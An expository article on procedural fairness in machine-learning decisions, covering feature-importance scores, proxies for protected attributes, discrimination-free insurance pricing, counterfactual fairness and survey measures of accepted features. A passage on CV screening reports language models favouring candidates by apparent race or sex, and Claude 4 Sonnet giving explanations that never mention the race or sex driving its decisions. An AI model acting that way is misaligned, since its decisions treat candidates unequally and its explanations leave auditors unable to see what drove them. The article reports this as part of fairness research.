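# Procedural Fairness in Automated Decisions: Rules on Which Features Count and How Much

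## What procedural fairness means for an automated decision

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. Psychologists and lawyers have studied it for about half a century, mostly in courtrooms and workplaces. Over the past decade, computer scientists have tried to apply the idea to machine learning models, the programs that banks, employers and courts fit to past cases and then use to score new ones. A model has no hearing to observe, but it has features (the facts about a person that go into it, such as income or years of schooling) and some way of weighing them. Attempts to measure its procedural fairness therefore tend to rely on rules about which features may count, and how much.

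Suppose a man and a woman apply for loans at a bank that scores applications. Both earn £60,000 a year and have 16 years of schooling, and their files differ only in sex. The bank approves both, the man mainly because of his income and the woman mainly because of her education. Did the bank treat them alike?

Anyone who looks only at results will say yes, but how the bank reached them gives a reason to hesitate, and that reason is partly practical. Suppose every applicant starts with 50 points and needs 58 for a loan. For a man, the bank adds 0.8 points for each £1,000 of income above the average of £50,000, and 1 point for each year of schooling above the average of 14. For a woman, it adds 0.2 points per £1,000 and 4 points per year. It subtracts points at the same rates below those averages. Our two applicants both score 60.

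A second pair of applicants each have £70,000 and 12 years of schooling. The man scores 64 and gets the loan, but the woman scores 46 and does not. In a third pair, each with £40,000 and 18 years of schooling, the woman gets the loan and the man does not. So the two formulas did no harm to the first pair only because of that pair's particular figures. If the second and third kinds of applicant are equally common among men and women, the bank will still approve both sexes at the same rate.

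### Where the distinction comes from

Early psychological research on fairness dealt with outcomes. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012) traces this research to J. S. Adams, who argued in 1965 that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with what someone else gets for their own efforts. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker extended the research to procedures. They ran simulated legal disputes and varied who controlled the presentation of evidence (process control) and who controlled the verdict (outcome control).

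Disputants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, even when a third party had full control of the verdict. According to Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, they preferred these procedures because they considered them fairer. This is why they favoured the American adversary trial over the European inquisitorial one, although a third party decides in both. Thibaut and Walker summarised this work in a 1975 book, and later researchers replicated the central finding many times. People accept even unwelcome outcomes more readily when they have had a say.

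Process control has no obvious counterpart for a loan applicant whose file passes through a model in a fraction of a second. The rules that the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed travel rather better. Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, was concerned with how groups and societies hand out rewards and resources, and suggested six rules by which people might judge the procedure for doing so:

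- consistency, meaning the same procedure for all people and at all times
- bias suppression, which keeps out the decision maker's self-interest and preconceptions
- accuracy, or reliance on good information and informed opinion
- correctability, a way to change or reverse wrong decisions
- representativeness, which means that the procedure reflects the concerns of everyone it affects
- ethicality, or fit with the moral standards people hold.

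Much of this was speculation in 1980, as Bobocel and Gosse point out, but supporting evidence came later, especially for consistency. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) counted four studies of how much weight people put on Leventhal's rules, and all four found consistency to be the main criterion. One of them separated consistency over time from consistency across people and found that consistency across people, the rule our bank breaks, mattered most.

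Tyler's own survey covered 652 Chicago residents with recent experience of the police or the courts. Seven things independently shaped their view of whether the authorities had acted fairly, including honesty, lack of bias and the chance to correct errors, but not consistency. One plausible explanation is that consistency is hard for a single citizen to see. A driver stopped by the police seldom knows how they treated the last driver. Similarly, the woman at the bank could not learn from her approval letter that income counts for four times as much in a man's file. If this explanation is right, the case for measuring consistency is stronger, because somebody with access to all the files can make a comparison that no applicant can.

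The founders also disagreed about how process and outcome relate. Leventhal held that people's sense of a fair outcome depends on their sense of a fair procedure. Thibaut and Walker thought the two were objectively independent, since a court can convict a guilty person after a flawed trial, but they accepted that the two overlap in people's minds. Both frameworks assumed that people care about fair procedures because they make fair outcomes more likely. Whether fair procedures have this effect in models is an empirical question, which is awkward for anyone who defends process rules on those grounds.

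### From people to models

The psychologists treated procedural fairness as a perception and measured it by asking people. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a paper on how people perceive algorithmic decisions, stays close to that tradition. It describes procedural justice as concerning "the processes, logic and deliberation behind a decision", and argues that organisations should explain the logic of their systems so that the people affected can judge whether it is just.

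Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, take a further step and treat fairness as a property of the model itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. On their definition a model is procedurally fair if its internal logic shows no prejudice or preference towards individuals or groups because of their inherent or acquired characteristics. For groups, they turn this into a condition on pairs of people. Write $\Phi(x)$ for a description of how the model handled person $x$. Then for any person $x$ in one group and any person $x'$ in the other,

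$$d_\Phi\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(x')\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_x(x, x') \approx 0,$$

where $d_x$ is a distance between two people's data and $d_\Phi$ a distance between two descriptions. In words, similar people from different groups should meet with similar reasoning. This is very nearly Leventhal's consistency across persons, written as a formula. Setting sex aside, our first two applicants are at distance zero from each other, and yet the bank reasoned about them quite differently.

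Rules on which features count and how much leave out much of Leventhal's list. They don't ensure accuracy, because if the bank has recorded both applicants' incomes wrongly but weighs the wrong figures identically, comparing the weights won't reveal the error. Correctability is missing too, because a feature's weight doesn't show whether an applicant can appeal to anyone. So is representation, since neither applicant had any say in which features the bank collected. The rules partly cover bias suppression and ethicality, since banning the use of sex is one way to suppress bias, and asking the public which features are acceptable is one way to find out people's moral standards.

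Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, rated five popular fairness criteria against all six of Leventhal's rules. The simplest criterion is to delete the protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts decisions). They rated it high on consistency and low on everything else, partly because of proxies, features that carry information about the protected attribute, as postcode can for race. They rated all five criteria low on correctability. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and rest on no survey or experiment, but the low ratings for correctability are hard to dispute. A model could satisfy every rule about features that anyone has proposed and still give a wrongly refused applicant no way to get the decision corrected, so "procedurally fair" means less when a computer scientist applies it to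 a model than it would for a court.

### Three ways to judge results

Outcome fairness, which many papers call distributive fairness, has more settled mathematics. Three criteria matter most. In what follows, $\hat{y}=1$ means the bank approves an applicant, $y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $s$ is the applicant's group, $m$ for men or $w$ for women.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a different bank. Sixty of the men would repay, and the bank approves 48 of them, along with 12 of the 40 men who would not. Forty of the women would repay, and the bank approves 32 of them, along with 12 of the 60 women who would not.

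Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval. The gap is

$$DP = |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=m) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=w)| = |0.60 - 0.44| = 0.16.$$

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, that is, equal true-positive rates:

$$EO = |P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=m, y=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=w, y=1)| = |48/60 - 32/40| = 0.$$

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for those who would not repay (equal false-positive rates). Wang and colleagues average the two gaps:

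$$EOD = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|12/40 - 12/60| + |48/60 - 32/40|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0) = 0.05.$$

*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) credits equalized odds to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) and keeps the measure's two gaps separate. This is stricter than averaging them, because an average can hide one large gap behind a small one.

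Wang and colleagues count a model as fair on each of these criteria if the gap is below 0.10, so this bank fails demographic parity and passes the other two. More generally, a bank whose male and female applicants repay at different rates has to choose which criterion to meet exactly. If a group's true-positive rate is $t$, its false-positive rate is $u$ and a share $p$ of it would repay, then its approval rate is $u + (t-u)p$. Two groups with the same $t$ and $u$ but different $p$ must therefore have different approval rates, unless $t = u$, in which case approval is unrelated to whether an applicant would repay.

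All three formulas contain the decision and the group, and two also contain the true label, but none contains the features. Two banks that approve exactly the same people will therefore get the same values, whatever their reasons. Telling the banks apart requires a description of those reasons, the $\Phi$ in the definition above. Importance scores are used to provide this description.

### How importance scores work

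An importance score measures how much one feature contributed to a model's output, for one person or on average. These scores are easiest to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The formula our first bank uses for men is linear, with weights of 0.8 on income (in thousands of pounds) and 1 on schooling.

One might take weight times value as the contribution, which would give 0.8 × 60 = 48 points for the man's income. But an applicant on the average income would get 40 of those points too, so they can hardly explain why this applicant did well. It makes more sense to count from the average. If $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, $x_j$ the person's value and $\bar{x}_j$ the average value, the score is

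$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j).$$

For the man, this gives 0.8 × (60 − 50) = 8 points for income and 1 × (16 − 14) = 2 for schooling. The formula for women gives 0.2 × 10 = 2 for income and 4 × 2 = 8 for schooling. Each pair adds up to 10, the difference between the applicant's total of 60 and the average of 50. The scores give "mainly for income" and "mainly for education" a definite meaning, since in each case the named feature contributes 8 of the 10 points.

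These numbers are also what SHAP gives for a linear model with independent features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It works for any model, and the recipe goes as follows. Start out knowing nothing about the applicant, so that the best guess at the score is the average, 50. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and write down how far each one moves the guess. Do the same for every possible order, then average. In a linear model with independent features the order makes no difference. Learning the man's income moves the guess by 8 points whether or not his schooling has already come out, and the recipe shrinks to the short formula above. (Without independence, his income would also be a clue to his schooling, and the two features would have to share the credit.)

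Order matters when features interact, as they do in our bank. Its two formulas amount to one model with sex as a third feature. Suppose half the applicants are women, and that sex, income and schooling are all independent. If the man's income is revealed before his sex, the guess rises by 5 points, because the average of the two income weights is 0.5. If it is revealed after his sex, the guess rises by 8. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so his income scores the average, 6.5. His schooling scores 3.5, calculated the same way. For the woman, income scores 3.5 and schooling scores 6.5.

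Sex scores exactly zero for these two applicants, even though the bank runs a separate formula for each sex. Learning that the applicant is a man raises the guess by 3 points if only his income is known and lowers it by 3 if only his schooling is known. These effects cancel out, and in all other cases learning his sex changes nothing. For the pair with £70,000 and 12 years of schooling, however, sex scores plus 4.5 for the man and minus 4.5 for the woman. An auditor who checked only the protected attribute's score for the first pair would pass this bank, but one who compared the man's and woman's income scores would not.

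Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues also published in 2017, reaches its scores by another route. It needs a reference input $r$, a starting point to measure from; the average applicant will do. Draw a straight line from the reference input to the actual applicant. At each point along it, note how quickly the output changes as feature $j$ changes, average those rates over the whole line, and multiply by the applicant's distance from the reference:

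$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In a linear model the rate of change is the weight at every input, so the score is $w_j(x_j - r_j)$. With the average applicant as the reference, the man again gets 8 and 2. With an applicant who has no income and no schooling as the reference, he gets 48 and 16. The model and the man are the same, so a score means little unless one knows the reference input. It is harder to determine whether such scores can be trusted to show what a more complicated model relies on.

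SHAP only requires running the model, but the number of possible feature orders grows so fast (20 features have more than two quintillion) that software usually has to estimate or take shortcuts. Integrated gradients requires a model with usable rates of change, so it works on neural networks but not on decision trees. When Wang and colleagues timed their fairness measure on simple models across nine datasets, it took 85 seconds on average with SHAP and a quarter of a second with integrated gradients.

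### What a rule could require

With these scores, we can state the disagreement fairly precisely. The zero-contribution rule gives the protected attribute no weight in the decision, so our bank would have to use the same formula for men and women. A second position, set out by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in 2018, allows only features that people accept as fair to use, so the bank would have to ask the public about income and schooling as well as sex. The equal-importance rule requires each feature to matter equally for comparable people in different groups, and the bank breaks it even with the first pair of applicants, who both got loans. The rival view is that decisions should be judged by their results and that a model may use group membership to improve them, so the bank could keep both formulas as long as the loans came out fairly.

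## Giving the protected attribute no weight

### The case for the rule

The moral argument for the zero-contribution rule is that nobody chooses their race or sex, so nobody should pay more for a loan, or await trial in jail, because of it. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) quotes a version of this argument from Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, who objected to basing sentences on "static factors and immutable characteristics". Holder's examples were education level, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood, so the argument applies to much more than race and sex. Anyone defending a rule that covers only those two needs a further reason to single them out.

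History provides a reason to give a protected attribute no weight, even where it does predict the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination*, point out that race can predict college grades partly because some minority students do worse when they fear confirming a prejudice about their group. A college that marked such applicants down would penalize them for that prejudice. The damage can also spread from one institution to the next. Someone who can't find steady work has trouble getting credit, then insurance, and may end up with less chance of a college place than before.

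Averages also misdescribe individuals. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles pension scheme that charged female employees more than men because women live longer on average. Many women die young, and the scheme charged them for years of pension they would never collect. Chief Justice Burger argued in dissent that nobody can know how long a particular person will live, so using averages is the closest anyone can get to treating people individually. His argument seems fair for lifespans, but much weaker where a decision maker could measure the relevant trait directly and uses sex to save effort.

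The rule is also easy to state and looks easy to check. An auditor can read the list of inputs without collecting data on outcomes or first getting agreement on which approval rates would be fair. The obvious way to comply is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness". This is standard practice in American criminal justice, where Yang and Dobbie found that all the commonly used algorithms leave out race and many leave out correlated features such as employment and education.

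### What happens when the column goes

Suppose a car insurer wants each customer's monthly premium to equal the expected cost of insuring them. Let $x$ be the hours a person drives on a typical day, and let $s$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. The true expected cost in pounds is

$$10 + 2x + 4s.$$

In a made-up example, half of an insurer's customers are men. Women drive 1 hour a day on average and men drive 3, with a variance of 1 within each sex. If the insurer uses both driving time and sex to set prices, it charges the average woman £12 and the average man £20. Half of that £8 gap comes from driving time and half from sex.

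Now the insurer deletes $s$ and fits a new regression on driving alone. The new weight on $x$ is the old weight plus whatever $x$ picks up from the missing feature:

$$2 + 4 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = 2 + 4 \times \frac{0.5}{2} = 3.$$

The premium becomes $10 + 3x$. An extra hour of driving costs the insurer £2, but customers now pay £3 for it, because someone who drives a lot is probably a man. A woman who drives 3 hours a day costs the insurer £16 and pays £19. The gap between the average man's premium and the average woman's has fallen only from £8 to £6, although sex is not an input to the model and any importance score for it is exactly zero.

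With only one other feature, the regression recovers the effect of sex rather badly, but a model with hundreds of features can do better. If those features together identify each customer's sex, the model can reproduce the original premiums, including the full £8 gap, without the sex column.

Few specialists dispute this. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, describes it as the one point of agreement among people who define fairness differently. In an experiment reported in Upturn's *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, removing demographic features from a real system's inputs did not prevent biased outputs. Removing the attribute can also make bias harder to find, because an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group to compare the groups.

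One response is to delete the proxies as well. American law on genetic discrimination does this, as Prince and Schwarcz explain: it forbids employers and health insurers to use family medical history as well as genetic test results. But Yang and Dobbie argue that nearly every input to a criminal risk score correlates with race, so a model that excluded them all would have almost no inputs left. The car insurer would have to stop using driving hours and charge everyone £16. That would close the gap completely, but people who hardly drive would subsidise people who drive all day.

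Better information can sometimes help. If men cost more only because they drive faster, an insurer that recorded speed would find that sex no longer helped predict costs, so driving hours would not act as a stand-in for sex. Prince and Schwarcz discuss this option and its drawbacks. Customers lose some privacy, and the extra data may also help a model infer who belongs to which group.

### Averaging the attribute out

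Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a different remedy. It has two steps, and the first looks like a violation of the rule:

1. Fit the model with the protected attribute included. Each permitted feature then gets only the weight it earns among people of the same group.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the population average of the attribute, whatever their own value.

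In the example, the first step recovers $10 + 2x + 4s$. The average of $s$ is one half, so the second step gives $12 + 2x$. An extra hour of driving costs £2 again, and the whole group shares the extra cost of insuring men.

| Premium | Average woman | Average man | Gap | Woman who drives 3 hours | Weight on sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 + 2x + 4s$ | £12 | £20 | £8 | £16 | 4 |
| $10 + 3x$ | £13 | £19 | £6 | £19 | 0 |
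| $12 + 2x$ | £14 | £18 | £4 | £18 | 0 |

Sex has zero importance in both of the last two models, so an auditor who looks only at that importance score can't tell the models apart. They differ in the weight they give driving, and nobody can tell whether that weight should be 2 or 3 without a model that includes sex. Anyone who wants to remove an attribute's influence therefore has to collect data on it first.

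Tests for proxies have the same problem. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for parts of a model that correlate closely with the protected attribute and also influence the output. Driving hours have a correlation of 0.71 with sex, which makes them a possible proxy in $10 + 3x$, but equally so in $12 + 2x$, where their weight is correct.

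Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, an American program that uses statistical profiles to decide which unemployed people to send to job-search services. They concluded that the method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a ban on contentious variables would lose. Prince and Schwarcz consider it one of the more promising answers to proxy discrimination, but they counted only 23 citations to the paper in the nine years after it appeared.

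Yang and Dobbie applied the idea to New York City's pretrial system, where judges decide whether to detain people before trial. Nearly all the commonly used algorithms they examined had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants, even though the algorithms excluded race. They tested two alternatives. One uses Pope and Sydnor's two steps, and the other fits the model on white defendants alone and applies it to everybody. (For the insurer, fitting on women alone would give $10 + 2x$, which has the same £4 gap but makes every premium £2 cheaper.) Both alternatives detained substantially fewer Black defendants than the commonly used algorithms.

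Prince and Schwarcz worry that a firm using this method might be tempted to use what it learns about how well race predicts its costs. They also doubt whether the method is lawful, since it handles race explicitly in order to neutralise it.

It also depends on the first step getting the weights right. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, used mortgage and German credit data to predict loan defaults with a lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The weights on the protected characteristics varied from one model to the next, and when Gillis gave every applicant the same race or sex, the models produced meaningfully different predictions and disparities. A lasso favours features that predict well with small weights, so when several carry much the same information, it may drop the protected attribute and use the others as proxies for it.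 The second step then has nothing to average out. This is a serious problem for the method, because most modern models use a similar penalty or device to avoid fitting noise.

Averaging also doesn't correct errors in the other features. Suppose the insurer's records overstate every man's driving by an hour. The regression, fitted to the recorded hours $x'$, then gives $10 + 2x' + 2s$, and averaging turns this into $11 + 2x'$. If a man and a woman each drive 1 hour, he pays £15 and she pays £13. Arrest records could easily cause a similar problem, since Yang and Dobbie note that they can reflect biased policing as well as past crimes.

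### Discrimination-free insurance prices

Insurance researchers have worked out a more general version of the averaging method. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich introduced it in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing* (2022), and their follow-up, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), sets out three prices. Write $d$ for the protected attribute and $\mu(x,d)$ for the expected cost of a customer with features $x$ and attribute $d$. This is the best-estimate price. The other two average it over $d$ in different ways:

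$$\text{unawareness price} = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x), \qquad \text{discrimination-free price} = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P^*(d).$$

The unawareness price is what an accurate model produces without $d$ as an input. It averages the groups' prices, weighting each by the chance that someone with these features belongs to that group, so the model in effect infers the customer's sex. If driving hours follow a bell curve within each sex, 88% of the people who drive 3 hours are men. The unawareness price for them is 0.12 × £16 + 0.88 × £20, or about £19.50. (The regression gave £19 because it fits a straight line.) The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everybody. With half the weight on each sex, the price for 3 hours is £18, the same as with Pope and Sydnor's method.

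The natural choice for $P^*$ is each group's share of the customers, but the resulting premiums may not cover the insurer's costs. Suppose a customer who drives $x$ hours costs $10 + 2x$ pounds if she is a woman and $10 + 4x$ if he is a man. The average woman drives 1 hour and costs £12, and the average man drives 3 hours and costs £22. With equal numbers of women and men, the average cost is £17. Equal weights give a premium of $10 + 3x$, which brings in only £16 per customer on average. Giving men three quarters of the weight raises the premium to $10 + 3.5x$ and brings in exactly £17. This is one reason the researchers leave $P^*$ open. Even when sex gets no weight, somebody must still decide how much men's higher costs should raise everyone's premium.

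*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the idea to sensitive attributes that are available only in privatised form. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) offers an alternative that leaves the insurer's pricing principle unchanged and handles several protected attributes at once.

All of these prices can leave a gap between what men and women pay. In the original example the gap was £4, all of it because men drive more. If men drive more because of how society treats men, part of that £4 is arguably an effect of sex too. According to the multi-task paper, a causal justification for its price holds only if claims follow a certain causal structure, which a regression can't establish.

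### Asking what would have happened

Counterfactual fairness tackles the matter head on. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In symbols, for a person with features $x$ and group $s$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s}(U) = y \mid X=x, S=s\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow s'}(U) = y \mid X=x, S=s\big)$$

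for every decision $y$ and every other group $s'$. Here $U$ stands for everything about the person that group membership did not cause, and the arrow means setting group membership to a value while leaving $U$ alone.

The definition requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose the insurer's graph has an arrow from sex to driving, with $x = 1 + 2s + u$, where $u$ is a person's own inclination to drive. A man who drives 4 hours has $u = 4 - 3 = 1$. With the same $u$, he would have driven 2 hours as a woman. His premium under $12 + 2x$ is £20, but as a woman he would have paid £16, so the averaging method fails the test.

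A premium of $16 + 2u$ passes, because nothing in it depends on sex. He pays £18 either way, and the gap between the average man and the average woman vanishes. But the insurer can't observe $u$ and has to calculate it from driving hours and sex. Written in terms of those, the premium is

$$14 + 2x - 4s.$$

So the model gives men a £4 discount. If a man and a woman both drive 3 hours, he pays £16 and she pays £20, although sex is the only difference the insurer can see between them. Under a rule meant to stop sex from influencing the price, the model gives sex a weight of minus 4. The bank's critics could object to this premium too, since it treats two otherwise identical customers differently.

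These two premiums reflect different readings of the same slogan. Under one, sex should make no difference between people who are now alike, while under the other it should make no difference to how a person's life turned out. An insurer can't ignore someone's sex and also compensate for its effect on their record.

Because the gap vanishes in examples like this one, critics have argued that counterfactual fairness is demographic parity under another name. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this, and the insurance example shows that a rule can satisfy either criterion without the other. The insurer could charge men $16 + 2u$ and women $16 - 2u$. If $u$ is spread evenly around zero in both groups, men and women face the same range of premiums, which satisfies parity, but almost everyone would have paid a different amount as a member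 of the other sex. If the insurer instead charges everyone $16 + 2u$, and the men who apply happen to be keener drivers than most men, men will pay more on average, although no individual's premium depends on sex.

Many people would think it reasonable to charge more for more driving, whatever the reason men drive more. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) allows for that view by distinguishing resolving variables, which are features that group membership affects in a way people accept as legitimate. If driving hours are a resolving variable, $12 + 2x$ is fair after all.

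Their linear example shows why a model may still need the attribute. Suppose that each fine also adds £3 to the premium, and that men get one more fine than women who drive the same hours, because the police stop men more often. Men then pay £3 extra that their driving doesn't explain. An insurer that can't use sex can stop this only by ignoring all fines, including those that reflect time on the road. An insurer that can use sex can subtract £3 from each man's premium and keep the rest of the information from the fines.

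A proxy, in their scheme, is a feature whose influence nobody accepts. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of using Candy Crush, a phone game, to approximate a person's sex. The rule against proxy discrimination requires that

$$P\big(\hat{Y} \mid do(R=r)\big) = P\big(\hat{Y} \mid do(R=r')\big)$$

for all values $r$ and $r'$ of the proxy $R$, where $do$ means forcing the proxy to take a value instead of merely observing it. If someone installed the game on every customer's phone, no premium should change.

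Prince and Schwarcz consider a lighter test, in which a firm must give regulators a plausible causal explanation for each feature. A life insurer that analyses photographs could defend using stained teeth, which suggest smoking, but could hardly defend using hairstyles. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a feature with a causal link to the outcome can't be acting as a proxy. The car insurer is a counterexample, because driving causes claims, yet a third of its weight in $10 + 3x$ acts as a proxy for sex.

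### Can anyone change a person's race?

All the formal causal rules need the right graph. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the rules on proxies and resolving variables both depend on one. The insurer's data may not show which graph is right. Being a man may lead people to drive more, or this insurer may attract men who drive a lot. If the first explanation is correct and driving is not resolving, the insurer should use $14 + 2x - 4s$. If the second is correct, $12 + 2x$ is enough.

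*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach by arguing that it makes explicit the assumptions behind people's intuitions about fairness, and that a rule at odds with the real causes can mislead. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that deleting a column avoids such assumptions. It helps less when a regulator and an insurer have drawn different causal graphs, since both can make their assumptions explicit and still disagree about the premium.

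The other objection is that the counterfactual is unclear. Imagining a Black applicant as white could mean changing the applicant's skin colour, ancestry, childhood neighbourhood, or how strangers classify them. Changing only skin colour ignores most of the ways race affects a person's life, but changing everything race has affected may leave too little of the person to compare.

One answer is to change the signal that a decision maker receives. Economists do this when they send employers identical CVs under different names. In an American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, applicants with African-American-sounding names were less likely to get interviews. Swapping names doesn't require deciding what race is, and rules about proxies benefit from the same approach. But a name swap measures only how the employer reacts. It can't show how race had already affected the schooling and jobs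 listed on the CV, which counterfactual fairness was meant to address. Addressing those effects requires a model of how unfairness gets into the features, which brings back the disagreement about the causal graph.

### When the attribute is not a column

A language model that screens CVs takes text as input, so it has no column for race or sex to delete. The text may still indicate either through a name, a pronoun or a college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested two ways of stopping such a model from using race and sex: putting an instruction in the prompt and altering the model's internal calculations.

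The tests included 111 real CVs from information technology, with names varied to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates. They compared how often a model recommended an interview for each group. Every prompt included one of four anti-discrimination instructions. The instructions worked in simple prompts, where four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The language about diversity in Meta's description does not seem to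 explain the bias, which was about as large without it.

Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning was also no use to an auditor. The researchers identified 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in the model's explanations.

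The internal method relies on the fact that a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Karvonen and Marks fed in examples that differed in race, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference (after some rescaling). This gives a direction $u$ in the space of activations along which the two groups tend to separate. They did the same for sex. Then, whenever the model processes a CV, they replace each activation $v$ with

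$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 1 and the other 3, every activation moves to 2 along that direction and stays put along all others at right angles to it. The correction applies to both directions, at every layer and for every piece of text. It is close in spirit to Pope and Sydnor's second step, which also gives everyone the same middling value.

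The method cut the gaps in the four open models to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. It also worked when the CVs signalled race less directly. The researchers removed names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the correction removed most of the difference, even though it was derived from separate synthetic examples that signalled race by name. The success of a correction built only for race suggests that race was at least part of the reason for the difference, though the colleges also differ in prestige.

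The side effects were small for most models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5. Gemma-3 12B lost the most, at 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks also describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may show different gaps. The tests covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and typically left out the detailed job descriptions a real recruiter would supply. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't apply the correction, because it can't access the model's activations.

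Swapping names is also a limited test, because it shows only whether a decision changes when the signal of race or sex changes and everything else stays the same. The premium of $10 + 3x$ would pass, since it ignores sex. A corrected language model might likewise ignore names and still put too much weight on a gap in employment because such gaps were more common in one group. The college test partly addresses this problem, but only for a clue that has little to do with the job. Checking the weight on an employment gap would require knowing how much such a gap affects someone's work, and the CVs contain no record of how the candidates later performed.

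## Using only the features people accept

A court that is barred from using race and sex to score defendants might still use their age, their school grades or their friends' arrests, and many people would object to those as well. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) proposes taking such objections into account by defining a model's procedural fairness as the share of people who consider every feature it uses fair to use.

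The researchers considered four reasons people may dislike a feature: nobody chooses it (age), nobody can assess it reliably (a borrower's opinions about bankruptcy), it is private, or it has no causal link to what the model predicts. A dataset rarely contains this information. A column of ages, for example, doesn't record that defendants can't change their age, so the researchers ask people about these properties. They trust people less to predict how a feature will affect the decisions, so they take those effects from the data and ask how people would judge a feature that had them.

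### Three ways to count acceptance

Let $U$ be everyone in a survey and $U_f$ the people who consider feature $f$ fair to use. For a model with a set of features $F$, the first measure is

$$\text{fairness}(F) = \frac{\left|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\right|}{|U|}.$$

The numerator is the number of people who accept all the features. The second measure works the same way, except that if a feature makes the model more accurate, it counts the people who would accept the feature on that condition. The third measure makes a similar change for features that increase disparity, meaning the difference in error rates between groups, and counts only people who would accept them despite the increase. A feature counts as raising accuracy if, used alone, it achieves at least 5% of the improvement that all the features achieve together. The test for disparity is similar.

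Suppose ten people, numbered 1 to 10, answer questions about three features a court might use. The table shows who says yes.

| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair even if it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 1–9 | 1–10 | 1–6 |
| Current charge | 1–8 and 10 | 1–10 | 1–7 |
| Age | 1–4 and 10 | 1–6 and 10 | 1 and 2 |

At least half the respondents accept each feature outright, but only respondents 1 to 4 accept all three, so the model scores 0.4 on the first measure. If prior offences and age make the model more accurate but the current charge doesn't, the second measure uses the middle column for prior offences and age and the first column for the charge. Respondents 1 to 6 and respondent 10 appear in all three entries, so the score is 0.7. If prior offences and age also increase disparity, only respondents 1 and 2 count towards the third measure,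 and the score is 0.2.

Adding a feature can only lower the first measure or leave it unchanged, because anyone who already rejects the model will still reject it when it uses more features. The losses also shrink as the set grows. Adding age to prior offences alone loses five people (respondents 5 to 9). Adding it to prior offences and the current charge loses only four, because respondent 9 had already objected to the charge. The researchers prove that all three measures behave this way.

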